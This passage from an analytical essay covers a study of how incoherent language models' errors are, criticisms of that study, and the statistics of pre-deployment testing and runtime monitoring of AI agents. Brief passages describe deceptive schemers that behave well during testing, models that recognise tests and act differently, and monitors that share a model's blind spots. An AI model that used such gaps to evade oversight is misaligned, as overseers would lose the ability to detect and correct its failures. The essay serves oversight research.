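error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. Incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and close to 1 if its mistakes nearly cancel out.

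For example, a model might answer a question with two possible answers correctly with probability p. If we score each answer by its squared distance from the correct one, the error is 2(1 − p), the variance is 2p(1 − p), and the incoherence is p.

| Chance of a correct answer | Error | Variance (also the chance that two runs disagree) | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
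| 90% | 0.2 | 0.18 | 90% |
| 99% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 99% |

The last model is the most incoherent, but its answers are far more predictable than the second model's. Incoherence describes the kind of errors a model makes, not how many it makes or how much its behavior varies overall.

The study covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were frontier models in the summer of 2025, and the Qwen3 family with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), 500 programming problems, and questions about the models' own attitudes, for example to being disconnected. Each model answered every question at least 30 times. On the science and general-knowledge questions, the worked examples in the prompt also changed, so the variance there comes from both prompt changes and random sampling.

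Errors became more incoherent on all the main tasks as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The effect of model size was less consistent.

| Setting | Change in incoherence as models get larger |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, easy questions | Falls |
| Qwen3, hardest questions | Tends to rise, but the trend is noisy |
| Gemma3, hardest MMLU questions | Tends to rise |
| Llama3, hardest MMLU questions | Does not rise |
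| Small transformers that imitate an optimizer | Rises |

Larger models were more accurate in all the language model families. On the hardest questions for Qwen3, bias fell faster than variance as the models grew, so a larger share of the remaining error came from variance.

The last row of the table comes from an artificial task in which Hägele and colleagues trained transformers with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the minimum of a quadratic function. They ran each transformer for 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points. The transformers used greedy decoding, so the variance came from the starting points. Larger transformers came closer to the minimum, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance.

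They also report an earlier survey by Sohl-Dickstein with 15 participants. Some ranked 60 people, animals, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and others ranked the same list by how consistently each pursued a single set of goals. The entities that the first group considered more intelligent seemed less coherent to the second. The survey measured people's impressions, and a large company may seem incoherent just because it has many goals.

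None of these experiments measured criticality. The paper describes language models as dynamical systems and argues that very few such systems optimize a fixed goal, but it includes no Lyapunov exponent, susceptibility or other measure of distance from a critical point. Even the optimizer experiment, which comes closest, did not track how the gap between two nearby starting points changes. The study is therefore evidence about whether behavior varies, which is the fourth premise, but it can't show that criticality causes the variation.

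### Objections to the study

Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain why longer reasoning is associated with more incoherence. To control for this, Hägele and colleagues split each model's answers to the same question at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but the answers with longer reasoning were considerably more incoherent.

This doesn't fully solve the problem. Some questions may have one answer that a short chain of reasoning can justify and several others that seem plausible only after a long one. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, regardless of the model. The researchers could not randomly assign attempts to be long or short. The closest they came was to raise the amount of reasoning allowed in the models' settings, which slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet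 4. Longer reasoning therefore looks more like a sign that a model is having difficulty than a cause of inconsistent errors.

Other critics object to the conclusions of the "Hot Mess" paper. Its abstract predicts a future in which AI systems sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* replies that, under the paper's definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent but could still pursue harmful goals. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. The critique also argues that the paper practically assumes away deceptive schemers, meaning models that hide their aims.

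When a schemer acted on its aims, it might consistently bring about an outcome its developers don't want, which the method would record as bias. A schemer that behaved well throughout testing would make few errors of either kind, and those could be ordinary, inconsistent mistakes.

Hägele and colleagues have accepted part of the criticism. In a revised blog post, they describe the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent and call the effect of longer reasoning their most robust finding. They also acknowledge that their method requires a well-defined correct answer, which limits what it can reveal about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. One of them has suggested a narrower name for what they measured, along the lines of "cross-sample error-consistency", according to a follow-up post, *from drift to hot mess failures variance in long horizon*.

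Incoherence in that narrower sense can be easier for overseers to correct than consistent error. Suppose a model gets a question wrong in 10% of runs, independently each time. A majority vote of five runs is wrong only 0.9% of the time. If the model makes the same mistake in every run, voting doesn't help, and comparing the runs doesn't reveal a problem. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging o4-mini's answers reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as expected from theory. They point out that averaging is often impractical when a model acts in the world, because nobody can reset the situation and try again.

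### What overseers can establish by sampling

The fifth premise is doubtful because people manage many hazards that they can't forecast individually. The Roots of Progress' *How to tame a complex system* argues that engineers can control an unpredictable system if they know how much it varies. They don't know when the next flood will come, but they can estimate the level that floods exceed once in 100 years on average and build levees to that height. A city can then plan for the remaining 26% chance of a higher flood over 30 years.

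The equivalent for a language model is an upper bound on how often it does something harmful. Suppose each run has probability p of such a failure. The chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. If no failures occur in n runs, overseers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this still allows in a million runs |
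|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

A single failure in 30,000 runs raises the limit from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.6 in 10,000. The limit holds however strongly the model amplifies small differences, even if two runs diverge after the first token, as long as the test runs are independent and resemble those in deployment.

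That condition is hard to meet because overseers need many different situations as well as many runs. Repeating a prompt reveals inconsistent failures but adds little information about consistent ones. If a model always fails in 0.5% of situations, a test of 300 situations has a 22% chance of including none of them. Overseers could then run each situation 100 times and see no failures in 30,000 runs.

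Deployment can also differ from testing in ways that more sampling won't correct. Some users look for prompts that make a model misbehave, and a model that can recognize a test may behave differently during one. The limit also applies only to the weights that overseers tested, not to a retrained model.

Criticality could matter again if the damage from a failure varies as widely as the size of an avalanche. Most of the expected damage would then come from rare, very large failures. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs has a 74% chance of not appearing in a test of 3,000 runs, so the test could estimate fairly well how often the model fails but estimate the average damage very poorly. Nobody seems to have measured whether the damage from language model failures varies this widely.

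Sampling is least useful for actions whose consequences are both enormous and irreversible. Showing that such an action has at most a one-in-a-million chance of occurring takes 3 million realistic runs, and even that chance may be too high. The fifth premise is nearly right for these actions, because overseers need to know what the model is about to do in each case. They can find out by checking each proposed action before it takes effect, without a long-range forecast.

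### Testing in advance and correcting along the way

Testing a model before deployment is a statistical forecast, while monitoring it as it works and stopping or correcting it is feedback control. One can get easier as the other gets harder. In Finlinson and colleagues' simulated network, average activity was noisiest at the critical point but also easiest to control there. That result doesn't transfer directly to a language model, because its overseers care about rare actions, not average activity.

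Monitoring can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose overseers want to limit uncaught failures to 1 in 20,000 runs. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone takes about 60,000 clean runs. They could instead test the model on 3,000 runs and the monitor on 60 staged failures. If all the runs are clean and the monitor catches every staged failure, the model probably fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs and the monitor probably misses fewer than 1 in 20 failures. Multiplying the two limits gives 1 in 20,000, with at least 90% confidence.

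This shortcut works only if the staged failures resemble real ones and the monitor doesn't make the same errors as the model. The second condition may become harder to meet as models get larger. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that larger models tend to make similar errors, even when they come from different companies, and that this similarity weakens oversight when one model evaluates another. If a model consistently made an error that its monitor also made, the monitor would miss it every time.

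The advantage of monitoring grows with the length of a task. If each action has a 0.1% chance of being a serious mistake, a task of 1,000 actions has a 63% chance of including at least one. A monitor that independently catches 95% of mistakes before they take effect reduces the chance that any takes effect to about 5%. A check at the end of the task would find the same mistakes, but by then the agent might have deleted files or sent a payment.

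Speed is therefore as important as accuracy. An overseer who reads an agent's log the next morning may understand what went wrong and still be unable to undo it. Overseers can compensate by requiring approval for irreversible actions, which gives them time to check those few steps before the agent takes them.
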